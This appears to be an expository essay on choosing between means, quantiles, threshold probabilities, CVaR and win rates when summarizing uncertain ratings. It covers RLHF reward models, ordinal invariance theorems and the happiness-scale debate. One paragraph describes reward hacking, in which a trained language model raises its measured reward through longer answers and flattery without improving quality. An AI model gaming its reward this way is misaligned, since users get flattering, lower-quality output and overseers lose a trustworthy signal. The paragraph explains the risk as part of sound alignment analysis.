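# Means, quantiles and threshold probabilities as objectives under uncertain ratings

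## Rating scales, reward distributions and the objectives compared

People rate services, products and the answers of language models on short scales, and their ratings rarely agree. One judge may give an answer 2 out of 5 and another may give it 5. Choosing the best option, or training a system to produce better ones, requires reducing each option's ratings to a single number. This is usually the mean. The main alternatives are the median, a lower quantile and the probability of reaching an acceptable rating.

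The choice of number can decide which option wins. Take three policies, A, B and C. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action; for a language model it is the set of probabilities with which the model produces each possible response to a prompt. Judges rate the output in five categories, and the three policies (the figures are invented) receive each rating with these probabilities:

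| Policy | 1 (bad) | 2 (poor) | 3 (fair) | 4 (good) | 5 (excellent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | .12 | .28 | .50 | .10 |
| B | .20 | .05 | .05 | .15 | .55 |
| C | 0 | 0 | .55 | .45 | 0 |

Most of A's ratings are 3s and 4s. More than half of B's are 5s, and a fifth are 1s. All of C's are 3s or 4s.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.58 | 3.80 | 3.45 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 3 |
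| 10% quantile | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of at least 4 | .60 | .70 | .45 |
| Probability of at least 3 | .88 | .75 | 1 |

B ranks first on the mean, the median and the probability of a rating of at least 4, but last on the 10% quantile and the probability of a rating of at least 3. C ranks first on those two, and A is in the middle on every row.

Reversals like this can occur only when the distributions cross. One distribution stochastically dominates another if, for every category, its probability of reaching that category or higher is at least as great. If B had dominated A, A could not have come out ahead in any row of the table. But B is more likely than A to get at least a 4 and less likely to get at least a 3, so their distributions cross. The distributions in the other two pairs also cross.

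*Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard et al., 2016) describes the E-model, a tool for planning speech networks that assumes quality ratings follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Under that assumption, the average determines every quantile and threshold probability, so if real ratings always had this shape, it would hardly matter which of these measures one maximized. At an average of 3.5, the model puts 69% of users at "good or better" and 8% at "poor or worse"; at 4.0, the figures are 89% and 2%. Policy B does not fit this pattern, because 25% of its ratings are "poor" or below despite an average of 3.80.

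### How each measure works

The rating distribution of a response or a policy gives the probability that it receives each category, as in the first table. Adding these probabilities from the lowest category up gives the cumulative distribution F(r), the probability of a rating of r or lower. For A, its values are 0, .12, .40, .90 and 1.

The mean is the sum of each category's number times its probability. It depends on the distances between the numbers 1 to 5, whereas quantiles and threshold probabilities depend only on their order. This matters because school grades and online ratings can be ranked but have no evident distance between them, as Rostek (2010) points out in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*.

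The τ-quantile, for a τ between 0 and 1, is the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches τ. Rostek writes it as an infimum, or greatest lower bound:

Q(τ) = inf{r : F(r) ≥ τ}

On a five-category scale, the infimum is the smallest category whose cumulative probability is at least τ. A's median (τ = 0.5) is 4, because its cumulative probability is .40 at 3 and .90 at 4. A's 10% quantile is 2, the first category where the cumulative probability (.12) reaches .10. B's 10% quantile is 1, because a fifth of its ratings are 1s.

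A threshold probability works the other way round, fixing an acceptable category k and giving the probability of a rating at or above it, which is 1 − F(k − 1). Economists have a near-identical rule, which Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, calls "utility mass" and defines as the probability of exceeding a critical value. With whole-number categories, exceeding 3 is the same as reaching 4. Telephone companies have long used the percentage of users at "good or better" in planning, which is the probability of a rating of at least 4. The last row of the second table is one minus the share at "poor or worse".

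The τ-quantile is at least k exactly when the probability of a rating of k or higher is greater than 1 − τ. A's median is therefore at least 4, because A gets a 4 or higher with probability .60, while C's median is below 4, because C does so with probability .45. With a quantile objective, the user fixes τ and maximizes the rating at that quantile, whereas with a threshold objective, the user fixes k and maximizes the probability of reaching it.

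A quantile does not depend on how bad the ratings below it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average rating within a given worst fraction of outcomes. It is named after value at risk, which is a quantile of financial losses. All three policies have a 30% quantile of 3, but their average ratings within the worst 30% differ. For B, the worst 30% consists of 20 percentage points of 1s, 5 of 2s and 5 of 3s, which average 1.5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for A and 3 for C. Because CVaR is an average, it depends on the distances between categories, just as the mean does.

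The win rate compares the rating distributions of two policies directly. It is the probability that a rating drawn from the first is higher than a rating drawn from the second, with ties counting as half. B has a win rate of about .64 against A and .68 against C.

Each of these rules discards information. Manski points out that any single number is limited in how well it can distinguish distributions, so every rule will treat some quite different distributions as equally good. For example, A, B and C have the same 30% quantile.

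### From ratings to a trained policy

Developers of language models often put human judgments to use through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard sequence. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate or compare responses, then gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Finally a training algorithm shifts the policy π towards responses with high scores, by maximizing

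E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives. The second term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under π than under π₀. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and a larger β holds them closer together.

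The expected-reward objective reduces a distribution to a single number twice. First, the score r(x, y) replaces any spread of opinion about one response. The expectation then averages these scores over responses and prompts. Anyone who prefers a quantile or a threshold probability has to specify which of these two summaries it should replace.

A threshold such as "at least 4" also has no meaning for a reward model trained on comparisons until somebody ties the model's scores to a rating scale. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

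Some newer reward models produce a distribution instead of a single score. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a model that can generate many scores for the same response, 32 in their experiments, which can be used to compute a mean, a variance or quantiles. Both papers use the mean for their main results. The first paper also tested the single most probable rating, but performance dropped by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because too many responses tied. Quantiles on a short scale can also produce many ties, because they can take only as many values as there are categories.

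Maximizing any of these numbers also risks reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), high reward and real quality are correlated early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. Longer answers and flattery are typical results. The KL penalty is partly a defence against this, because it discourages unusual outputs. The choice of summary could matter too, since inflated ratings at one end of the scale may change the mean but not a given quantile.

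### Where the spread comes from

The first table does not tell anyone why B's ratings vary so much, and the right treatment of the spread depends on the reason.

People may simply disagree. Wang, He and colleagues analysed HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a dataset in which several people rated the same response from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings spanned two points or more on 43% of the responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings. Those responses look more like B than like A. Collecting more ratings will not remove this kind of spread. As raters are added, the standard error of the mean shrinks towards zero, but the standard deviation of the ratings settles at a fixed value. Hoßfeld and colleagues insist on this distinction.

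Dataset builders often remove disagreement between annotators before the ratings are used to train a model. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and then dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still lay more than two points apart, about 10% of the samples. A low quantile computed from the remaining ratings will probably be higher than one computed from all the original ratings.

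A single judge can also be unsure. According to *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P-P Plot* (2020), even an ideal judge will alternate between "fair" and "good" if an item's quality falls between the two. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the overall similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later saw the same pair in reversed order. They gave the same rating both times in 16 of 24 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that two judges who hold the same opinion may still give ratings one point apart.

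Language models used as judges also give inconsistent verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three such judges, running each three times with identical prompts and settings. On a benchmark of conversations, where the judge picks the better of two chatbots or declares a tie, the most consistent judge reached the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In spotting summaries that contradict their source, a majority vote over the three runs was more accurate than a single run for every judge, as one would expect if the variation is mostly noise. The weakest judge rose from 59.1% to 61.4% and the strongest from 79.4% to 80.6%. This is a reason to average each judge's repeated verdicts before computing any lower quantile across judges, because otherwise a judge's inconsistency lowers the response's score.

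A reward model can also be wrong about a response on which people would all agree, because it was trained on a limited amount of human feedback. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls this epistemic uncertainty and observes that most reward models output a single score, which leaves it out. One way to detect it is to train several models and compare their scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten independently trained reward models and measures the variance of their scores for the same prompt and response. More or better training data should reduce this variance, but it would not reduce real disagreement among people.

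In practice, a model's own uncertainty is hard to separate from disagreement among annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets the width of its model's output as a sign of both. Wang, He and colleagues offer a partial check. They sorted responses by how much people had disagreed about helpfulness and counted how often their model's draws fell into separate clusters. This happened 63% of the time when people had given both low and high ratings, so the model does track disagreement, but it still happened 38% of the time when all the human ratings lay within one point of each other. A good part of the modelled spread therefore has some other source, and choosing responses by a lower quantile combines concern for dissatisfied people with caution about the model's errors.

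The last source is the policy, which may respond differently each time and will face many prompts. A, B and C are pooled distributions that combine the ratings over all prompts, responses and judges, so they don't show whether ratings vary within responses or between them. B's figures would arise if every response split its judges in the same way, with a fifth giving it a 1 and over half a 5. They would also arise if the judges were unanimous about every response and a fifth of the responses got a 1. Both cases have a mean of 3.80 and a pooled 10% quantile of 1. If one instead computes the 10% quantile separately for each response and then averages over responses, the result is still 1 with split judges but 3.80 with unanimous judges, because each response's quantile is then just its rating.

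## Which objectives are unaffected by how rating categories are spaced

The numbers 1 to 5 stand for bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, but any five increasing numbers could stand for them. A respacing replaces one such set of numbers with another and keeps the categories in the same order. An objective has ordinal invariance if it ranks options the same way under every respacing. The mean does not have this property. The table gives the means of policies A, B and C under six spacings, with the judges' verdicts unchanged.

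| Values of the five categories | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.58 | 3.80 | 3.45 | B, A, C |
| −0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.45 | A, B, C |
| −5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.58 | 2.60 | 3.45 | A, C, B |
| −6, −5, 3, 4, 4.1 | 2.65 | 1.56 | 3.45 | C, A, B |
| 1, 1.2, 3.8, 4, 5 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 3.89 | C, B, A |
| 1, 1.4, 3.6, 3.8, 5 | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.69 | B, C, A |

Three policies have six possible orders, and all six appear. Whoever picks the numbers can put any of the three first or last.

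B can lose its lead under plausible spacings, although some of those in the table are far-fetched. With the other categories at 2, 3, 4 and 5, A overtakes B when category 1 drops below −0.1, and C overtakes B below −0.75. At −0.5, the step from bad to poor counts two and a half times as much as the step from poor to fair. The last two rows even keep the ends of the scale at 1 and 5 and move only the categories between them.

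### When the mean gives the same ranking under every spacing

Call the category values v₁ to v₅, and write S(k) for the probability of a rating in category k or higher. Every rating earns v₁ plus all the gaps between v₁ and its own category, so the mean is

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·S(2) + (v₃ − v₂)·S(3) + (v₄ − v₃)·S(4) + (v₅ − v₄)·S(5)

Subtracting one mean from another cancels v₁ and leaves the sum of four differences in S, each multiplied by a gap. The gaps can be any positive numbers, while the differences in S depend only on the ratings.

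If one option stochastically dominates the other, none of the four differences is negative, so the dominant option has at least as high a mean whatever the gaps are. If neither dominates, each option is more likely than the other to reach some category. Widening the gap just below such a category far enough gives the higher mean to the option that is more likely to reach it. The mean therefore ranks two options the same way under every spacing exactly when one of them dominates the other.

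For A, B and C the differences are:

| | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) | S(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +.20 | +.13 | −.10 | −.45 |
| A minus C | 0 | −.12 | +.15 | +.10 |
| B minus C | −.20 | −.25 | +.25 | +.55 |

Every row contains both positive and negative entries, so no policy dominates another, and respacing the categories can reverse any of the three comparisons. The zero appears because neither A nor C ever receives a 1, so moving category 1 never affects their order.

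Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, trace the equivalence to 1960s papers on expected utility, in which the increasing function was a person's utility for income. They also cite a 1978 result that one distribution dominates another exactly when all its quantiles are at least as high and some quantile is higher. Together, the two results explain why means and quantiles can rank two policies in opposite orders only when the distributions cross.

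Health economists use the same condition for surveys in which people describe their own health as bad, fair or good. Allison and Foster introduced it to the field in 2004, according to Madden (2012) in *Methods for Studying Dominance and Inequality in Population Health*. Silber and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables*, give an example of why it is needed. One population has shares of .4, .2 and .4 in three ordered categories, and another has .2, .6 and .2. If the categories are given the values 1, 2 and 3, both means are 2. With 1, 4 and 9, the first population has the higher mean, 4.8 against 4.4. With 1, 4 and 5 (a case added here), the second has the higher mean, 3.6 against 3.2.

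Silber and Yalonetzky identify two ways to handle such data. An analyst can assign numbers to the categories and keep only the conclusions that hold for every admissible choice of numbers, or can work from the frequencies alone. The first way is safe, but it leaves A, B and C unranked, so choosing one of them requires a rule that goes beyond dominance.

### Quantiles and threshold probabilities

Manski proved in 1986 that quantiles and threshold probabilities both have ordinal invariance. Let m be the strictly increasing function that turns the old category values into the new ones. Let F be an option's cumulative distribution before the change and H its cumulative distribution afterwards. A rating is at or below m(t) on the new scale exactly when it was at or below t on the old one, so

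H(m(t)) = F(t)

Madden pictures the cumulative distribution as a staircase, where respacing the rating categories changes the width of the steps but not their height.

The staircase reaches the height τ at the same category before and after the respacing, so the new τ-quantile is m applied to the old one:

Q_τ(H) = m(Q_τ(F))

Because m is strictly increasing, it preserves the ranking by quantile (Manski's Proposition 1). For example, with the values −6, −5, 3, 4 and 4.1, the medians are 4 for A, 4.1 for B and 3 for C. The order by median is still B, A, C, as it was with the values 1 to 5, although the mean now puts C first and B last.

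Proposition 4 deals with the probability of exceeding a critical value c. After the respacing the critical value becomes m(c), and

1 − H(m(c)) = 1 − F(c)

Here the number itself stays the same, and so does the ranking.

The proposition holds only if the threshold moves with the labels. Suppose someone defines an acceptable rating as anything above 3.5 and then numbers the categories 1, 1.2, 3.8, 4 and 5. "Fair" now counts as acceptable, the probabilities for A, B and C become .88, .75 and 1, and the order changes from B, A, C to C, A, B. The threshold must therefore be a category, such as "good", not a number.

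Changing the spacing of the categories preserves only the ranking of policies by a quantile, not the size of the differences between them. B's median exceeds A's by 1 on the ordinary scale and by 0.1 on the scale that ends in 4 and 4.1. The size of the difference doesn't affect which policy has the highest median, but it does matter when medians are averaged over prompts or when a training method subtracts a KL penalty from a quantile. Suppose one policy has medians of 1 and 5 on two prompts and another has medians of 2 and 3. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, but moving category 1 to −5 lowers its average to 0 and puts the second policy ahead.

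Comparing a single quantile uses so little information that options can tie, and Manski proposes breaking ties with further quantiles. A, B and C tie on the 30% quantile, and comparing their 10% quantiles then gives the order C, A, B. The combined rule is still invariant because each of its comparisons is invariant.

### Why quantiles are the only summaries that move with the scale

One might hope for a summary that behaves like a quantile under respacing but uses more of the distribution. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that no such summary exists if it is to meet three conditions:

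- **Ordinal covariance.** Respacing the ratings and then summarizing them gives the same number as summarizing them first and then respacing the result. This must hold for every strictly increasing, continuous function that maps the number line onto itself.
- **Monotonicity.** If one distribution stochastically dominates another, its summary is at least as high.
- **Upper semicontinuity.** Where the summary jumps, it takes the higher value.

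Any summary that satisfies all three is a quantile, with the same τ for every distribution.

The third condition, upper semicontinuity, only determines the quantile in a borderline case. Suppose an option receives a rating of 2 with probability p and 5 otherwise. Its median is 5 if p is below one half and 2 if p is above it. When p equals one half, which is also τ for the median, the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches τ is 2, and the lowest at which it exceeds τ is 5. Upper semicontinuity gives the second kind of quantile. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, restate the theorem for both kinds and show that lower semicontinuity gives the first.

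The proof is short on a scale with finitely many categories. As Bellini and Peri explain, Chambers begins with options that have only two possible ratings, a lower rating x with probability p and a higher rating y with probability 1 − p. The summary must be x or y. If it were any other number, some respacing would move that number while keeping x and y in place. Covariance would then require a different summary for the same distribution.

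Only p can determine whether the summary is x or y, because respacing the categories can turn any pair of ratings into any other pair. By monotonicity, the summary can switch only once as p rises, from y to x. If τ is the switching point, lower semicontinuity implies that the summary is x when p equals τ.

Take an option with any number of categories, and let p be its probability of a rating below category k. If p is less than τ, the option dominates one with probability p in the lowest category and the rest in k. The dominated option has summary k, so the original's summary is at least k. If p is τ or more, an option with probability p in category k − 1 and the rest in the top category dominates the original. The dominating option has summary k − 1, so the original's summary is at most k − 1. The summary is therefore the lowest category at which the cumulative probability reaches τ, which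 is the τ-quantile.

Monotonicity is needed to rule out summaries such as the mode, the most frequent category. Stevens, who classified scales of measurement in 1946, counted the mode among the statistics permissible for ordinal data, as Silber and Yalonetzky note. Like a quantile, it stays in the same category when the categories are renumbered in the same order. But the mode can be lower for the dominating option. Suppose one option has 45% 3s and 55% 4s, and another has 40% 3s, 30% 4s and 30% 5s. The second dominates the first, but its mode is 3 and the first option's is 4.

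Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, found that a slightly stronger form of covariance makes the other two conditions unnecessary. They require the summary to commute with every increasing continuous function, including functions that are flat in places. A flat stretch merges categories by giving them the same value. Only quantiles meet this requirement. The mode fails it, as the second option above shows. The mode there is 3, but when 4 and 5 merge, the merged category has 60% of the ratings and becomes the mode, even though the value of 3 has not changed.

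The axiom cannot be strengthened further to cover increasing functions that jump. Fadina and colleagues show this with a continuous distribution whose summary is r. One function maps every value from r upwards to 1 and every value below r to 0. A second function is identical except that it maps r itself to 0. Because r has probability zero, both functions produce the same distribution, so the summary must be the same. Covariance would require the summary to be 1 for the first function and 0 for the second.

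A rating scale may also be reversed, so that 1 is best. If the summary must commute with decreasing continuous functions as well as increasing ones, only the median remains, provided the distribution has no gaps. On a rating scale, the median can fall in a gap between two categories, and reversing the scale then swaps its lower and upper versions.

Rostek reached quantile maximization by another route, from axioms about choices between uncertain acts.

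### How threshold probabilities escape the theorem

Threshold probabilities do not change when the rating categories are respaced, even though they are not quantiles. This does not contradict Chambers, because ordinal covariance makes sense only for a summary that is a point on the rating scale and can move with it, which a threshold probability is not. For example, B's probability of reaching "good" is .70 whether "good" has the value 4 or 40.

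A second theorem by Fadina and colleagues comes closer, because it concerns rankings rather than values. Under this theorem, a ranking that is unchanged by every increasing continuous relabelling must be that of a quantile, its reverse, or complete indifference. The theorem assumes certainty equivalents, meaning that for every uncertain option there is some sure rating that is exactly as good. B has no certainty equivalent under threshold probabilities, because it reaches the threshold with probability .70 and a sure rating does so with probability 0 or 1. The theorem also concerns a single ranking of distributions over numbers, so a threshold would have to stay at the same number under every relabelling, and the example with 3.5 showed that such a threshold is not invariant.

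In *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025) show that quantiles and threshold probabilities share a property. If a new distribution has, at every category, the higher of two distributions' probabilities of reaching it, then each of its quantiles and threshold probabilities is the higher of the two original values. The same holds with "lower" in place of "higher". Combining A and B by taking the higher probabilities gives a median of 5 and a .70 probability of at least 4, each the higher of the two original values. The mean of the new distribution is 4.13, which is higher than the mean of either A or B.

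Unlike threshold probabilities, quantiles satisfy nondegeneracy, which requires different sure ratings to have different values. A threshold at 4, for example, gives a sure 4 and a sure 5 the same value. The only objectives unaffected by spacing that satisfy both nondegeneracy and lower semicontinuity are Λ-quantiles, up to a relabelling of their values. A Λ-quantile is a quantile whose level may change along the scale.

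A simple two-level Λ-quantile could equal the median if the median is below 3, the 10% quantile if that is above 3, and 3 otherwise. A, B and C would then all score 3. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) treats ordinal covariance as a matter of degree and shows that such a rule commutes with only those respacings that leave its switching point, here 3, unchanged. Ordinary quantiles commute with every increasing continuous respacing, and the mean only with changes of zero point and unit, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. A two-level rule lies in between and, like a threshold, needs one anchored category.

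Invariance alone is easy to obtain, because any formula that uses the probabilities of the categories and ignores their labels has it. Manski cites Arrow's 1951 observation that the probability of exceeding a critical value is itself an expectation. On a five-category scale, the probability of at least 4 is the mean when the categories are given the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. When economists attach fixed weights to categories in this way, Silber and Yalonetzky call it implicit scaling. Using a threshold therefore still means choosing a spacing, and a very crude one, in which 1, 2 and 3 are equally bad and 4 and 5 equally good. The advantage is that the user has to defend one cut-off category instead of a set of distances.

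### Win rates

The win rate against a fixed reference is also a mean with built-in values. Ties count as half a win, so the value of category k is the reference's probability of a rating below k plus half its probability of exactly k. With C as the reference, the five categories have values 0, 0, .275, .775 and 1. Averaging these values gives win rates of .56 for A, .68 for B and .50 for C against itself. Respacing the original scale doesn't change these win rates, because it doesn't change which of two ratings is higher.

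The reference's ratings determine the spacing between categories. The gap between two neighbouring categories is the average of the reference's probabilities in them, so it is large where the reference has many ratings and zero where it has none. C never receives a 1 or a 2, so 1s and 2s are equally bad in a comparison with C, and B's many 1s count against it no more than 2s would.

A weaker reference reverses the order. If half its ratings are 1s and half are 2s, the five categories are worth .25, .75, 1, 1 and 1, and the win rates are .97 for A, .84 for B and 1 for C. With this reference, a 1 lowers the win rate heavily, while a 3 counts as much as a 5. Respacing the categories changes neither this ranking nor the previous one.

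Comparing policies directly avoids the need to choose a reference, but the results may not form a ranking. For example, suppose policy L always receives a 3, policy M receives a 4 with probability .6 and a 1 otherwise, and policy N receives a 5 with probability .4 and a 2 otherwise. M beats L with probability .60, and L beats N with probability .60. But N beats M with probability .64, because a 5 always wins and a 2 wins when M receives a 1. Each policy loses to one of the others more often than not, so none is best.

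Such a cycle cannot arise when every policy is compared with the same fixed reference, because each policy then has a single score. But ranking policies by that score may contradict their direct comparison. If L is the reference, M scores .60 and N scores .40, although N usually beats M. Direct win rates among A, B and C happen not to cycle, because B beats A and C, and A beats C.

### CVaR and penalties for spread

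CVaR is also an average, so changing the spacing between categories can reverse how it ranks two options. If the worst fifth of one option's ratings is half 1s and half 4s, and the worst fifth of another's is all 2s, the first option has the higher CVaR, 2.5 against 2. Changing the value of category 1 to −5 lowers the first option's CVaR to −0.5, so the second option then ranks higher.

CVaR's ranking can also depend on the spacing, though less than the mean's does. CVaR is the mean of the worst part of a distribution, so if one policy's worst part dominates another's, that policy has the higher CVaR under every spacing. The worst 30% of C's ratings are all 3s, A's are two fifths 2s and three fifths 3s, and B's are mostly 1s. C's worst part dominates A's, and A's dominates B's, so CVaR at the 30% level ranks the policies C, A, B under every spacing.

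The guarantee no longer holds when the fraction is larger. Within the worst half, A averages 2.96 and B averages 2.60, but that half includes some of B's 5s. Changing the top category's value from 5 to 50 raises B's average to 7.10 and leaves A's unchanged. A smaller fraction makes CVaR less dependent on the spacing but uses fewer of the ratings.

Subtracting the variance from the mean is another common way to discourage spread, but it is more fragile than the mean alone because a change of unit can change its ranking. With the values 1 to 5, the mean minus the variance is 2.90 for A, 1.24 for B and 3.20 for C. If the same ratings are written as 0.1 to 0.5, the means shrink by a factor of ten and the variances by a factor of a hundred, so the penalty becomes much smaller relative to the mean. The scores become .351, .354 and .343, and B moves from last place to first.

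Subtracting the standard deviation solves the problem of units, because the standard deviation scales with the mean when the units change. The ranking still depends on spacing, since this rule puts C first with the values 1 to 5 but B first when the top category is set to 50. Penalizing the variance can also violate dominance. An option that always receives a 1 scores 1, while an option with equal numbers of 1s and 5s scores −1, because its mean is 3 and its variance is 4.

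A similar problem has arisen with measures of spread in real data. In Madden's comparison of self-assessed health in Ireland from 2003 to 2006, inequality indices designed for ordered categories gave rankings of the years that had very little correlation with those from indices computed after converting the answers to numbers.

### Merging and splitting categories

An objective that is unaffected by respacing, which changes only the categories' values, can still change when the categories themselves do. Suppose a survey designer merges "fair" and "good" and the judges otherwise answer as before. The threshold "good or better" no longer exists. The nearest replacements are "at least fair", on which A beats B by .88 to .75, and "excellent", on which B beats A by .55 to .10. The merger also lowers A's win rate against C from .56 to .49, because many of A's narrow wins become ties, and C is now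 slightly ahead.

Quantiles are more robust to merging and splitting categories. The covariance that Fadina and colleagues require extends to merging, so a merger can turn a difference between two quantiles into a tie but cannot reverse it. For example, merging "good" and "excellent" gives A and B the same median, although B's was higher before. Splitting a category can break a tie in either direction but preserves strict differences. All this assumes that judges sort the same opinions into coarser or finer categories. Judges who see seven labels instead of five may use the whole scale differently, which could reverse comparisons under any objective.

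If categories are merged until only two remain, acceptable and unacceptable, there is only one gap, so dominance orders every pair of distributions and spacing cannot matter. The mean, the threshold probability and the win rate therefore all rank options the same way. Manski and Tetenov prove a related result in statistical decision theory: when losses take only two values, judging decision rules by their mean loss eliminates the same rules as judging them by dominance. The ranking still depends on where the designer cuts the scale. Cutting below "good" ranks the options B, A, C, while cutting below "fair" ranks them C, A, B.

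## Whether the distances between rating categories mean anything

A rater who calls one answer "fair" and another "good" tells us which is better but not by how much. Any increasing set of numbers assigned to the categories therefore fits the ratings. On this view, the mean depends on a choice of numbers that cannot be checked against the ratings.

One objection is that raters may use the categories as roughly equal steps. Someone who picks 4 on a scale printed as 1 to 5 may intend to place the answer three quarters of the way from worst to best, in which case the numbers are part of what the rater meant.

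Other choices may also reveal distances. If a user is indifferent between a "fair" answer and an even chance of a "poor" or a "good" one, an economist would usually put "fair" halfway between the two. But this assumes that the user maximizes an average, so it will not persuade someone who maximizes a quantile.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, cite evidence that does not involve gambles. Reported satisfaction with jobs, housing and health predicts later decisions to quit almost linearly, so each step on the scale goes with a similar change in how often people quit. People also tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two categories, so response times contain some information about distance.

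Even if the rating categories were equally spaced in perceived quality, a developer would still have to decide what to maximize. They may accept that "bad" is as far from "poor" as "fair" is from "good" and still think it much more important to improve a bad answer to poor than a fair one to good.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued about the spacing of categories most thoroughly in research on happiness. The General Social Survey in the United States asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare the average happiness of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that researchers can almost never tell from the answers alone which group's average is higher.

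Bond and Lang's argument concerns the happiness behind the answers, which can vary within a category. With three categories, group X is certain to have a higher average than group Y only if nobody in X chose the lowest category, nobody in Y chose the highest, and the share of X in the highest category is at least as large as the share of Y in the middle one. The first two conditions allow no exceptions because happiness has no lower limit in the lowest category and no upper limit in the highest, so a single member of X in the lowest category could be miserable enough to pull X's average below Y's. Their empirical appendix (2018) examines nine prominent findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and none of them meets the conditions.

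Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness has a normal distribution in each group. Suppose the first group has the higher mean, μ₁ against μ₂, and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂. Bond and Lang replace each level of happiness h by exp(c·h), with c above zero. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group's mean becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

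The spread now raises the mean. If the second group has the larger spread, it draws level when

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

and leads for any larger c. If the second group has the smaller spread, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. Only exactly equal variances protect the ranking, and Bond and Lang rejected equality in every case they tested.

For example, if the means are 1 and 0.8 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the groups' transformed means are equal at c = 0.91. To show how extreme such a transformation is, Bond and Lang compare the skewness of the resulting distributions with that of American incomes, whose mean is at the 74th percentile. Here the transformed means are at the 68th and 71st percentiles of their distributions, so the ranking can reverse even if happiness is less skewed than income.

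One of the nine findings is the Easterlin paradox, that rising national income has not brought higher reported happiness. In American data from 1973 to 2006, assuming normality, higher national income went with slightly lower average happiness and a smaller spread. Stretching the bottom of the scale therefore raises the average for richer years relative to poorer ones. The negative relation disappears at c = 0.68, but it takes a much stronger stretch, c = 2.25, for a positive relation to become statistically significant at the 5% level.

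### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, reply that respondents use such scales roughly linearly, so many of the reversals are possible only in theory. They also show that relabelling can reverse an effect only if the effect differs across the distribution of happiness, as when something moves people out of both the lowest and the highest category.

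Kaiser and Vendrik's test uses one regression for each boundary between neighbouring categories to estimate how a variable affects the chance of a rating below that boundary. If all the estimates have the same sign, no relabelling can reverse the result. This is the dominance condition for means, with control variables added. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

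Deciding what is implausible requires a measure of unevenness. Kaiser and Lepinteur divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring category values by its largest possible value. The resulting "cost" is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale.

They then asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and to show with sliders how far apart the eleven categories had seemed. After corrections for inattention and low effort, the average cost was 0.174. About 36% of respondents said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had costs above 0.5. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear. However, sliders left at their random starting positions have an average cost of about 0.3, so the typical respondent was no closer to equal steps than to random ones.

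Other methods gave similar or lower figures. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. The gaps between the average heights in neighbouring categories had a cost of about 0.14. This supports near-equal steps for a quantity that has a natural unit, but it is less clear whether people rate an essay or a piece of advice the same way.

This measure can also be applied to policies A, B and C. For categories numbered 1 to 5, the smallest cost at which two means draw level is

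|M| / (4√(3V))

where M is the difference between the means and V is the variance of the four differences in the probability of reaching each category. (The formula holds as long as the spacing it implies keeps every gap positive, as it does here.) A draws level with B at a cost of 0.13, when the categories have the values 1, 2.22, 3.38, 4.34 and 5. C draws level with B at 0.15 and with A at 0.18. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat costs of 0.15 to 0.20 as typical, so any of the three comparisons could reverse under a spacing that real raters might use. The comparison is rough, because their survey had eleven categories.

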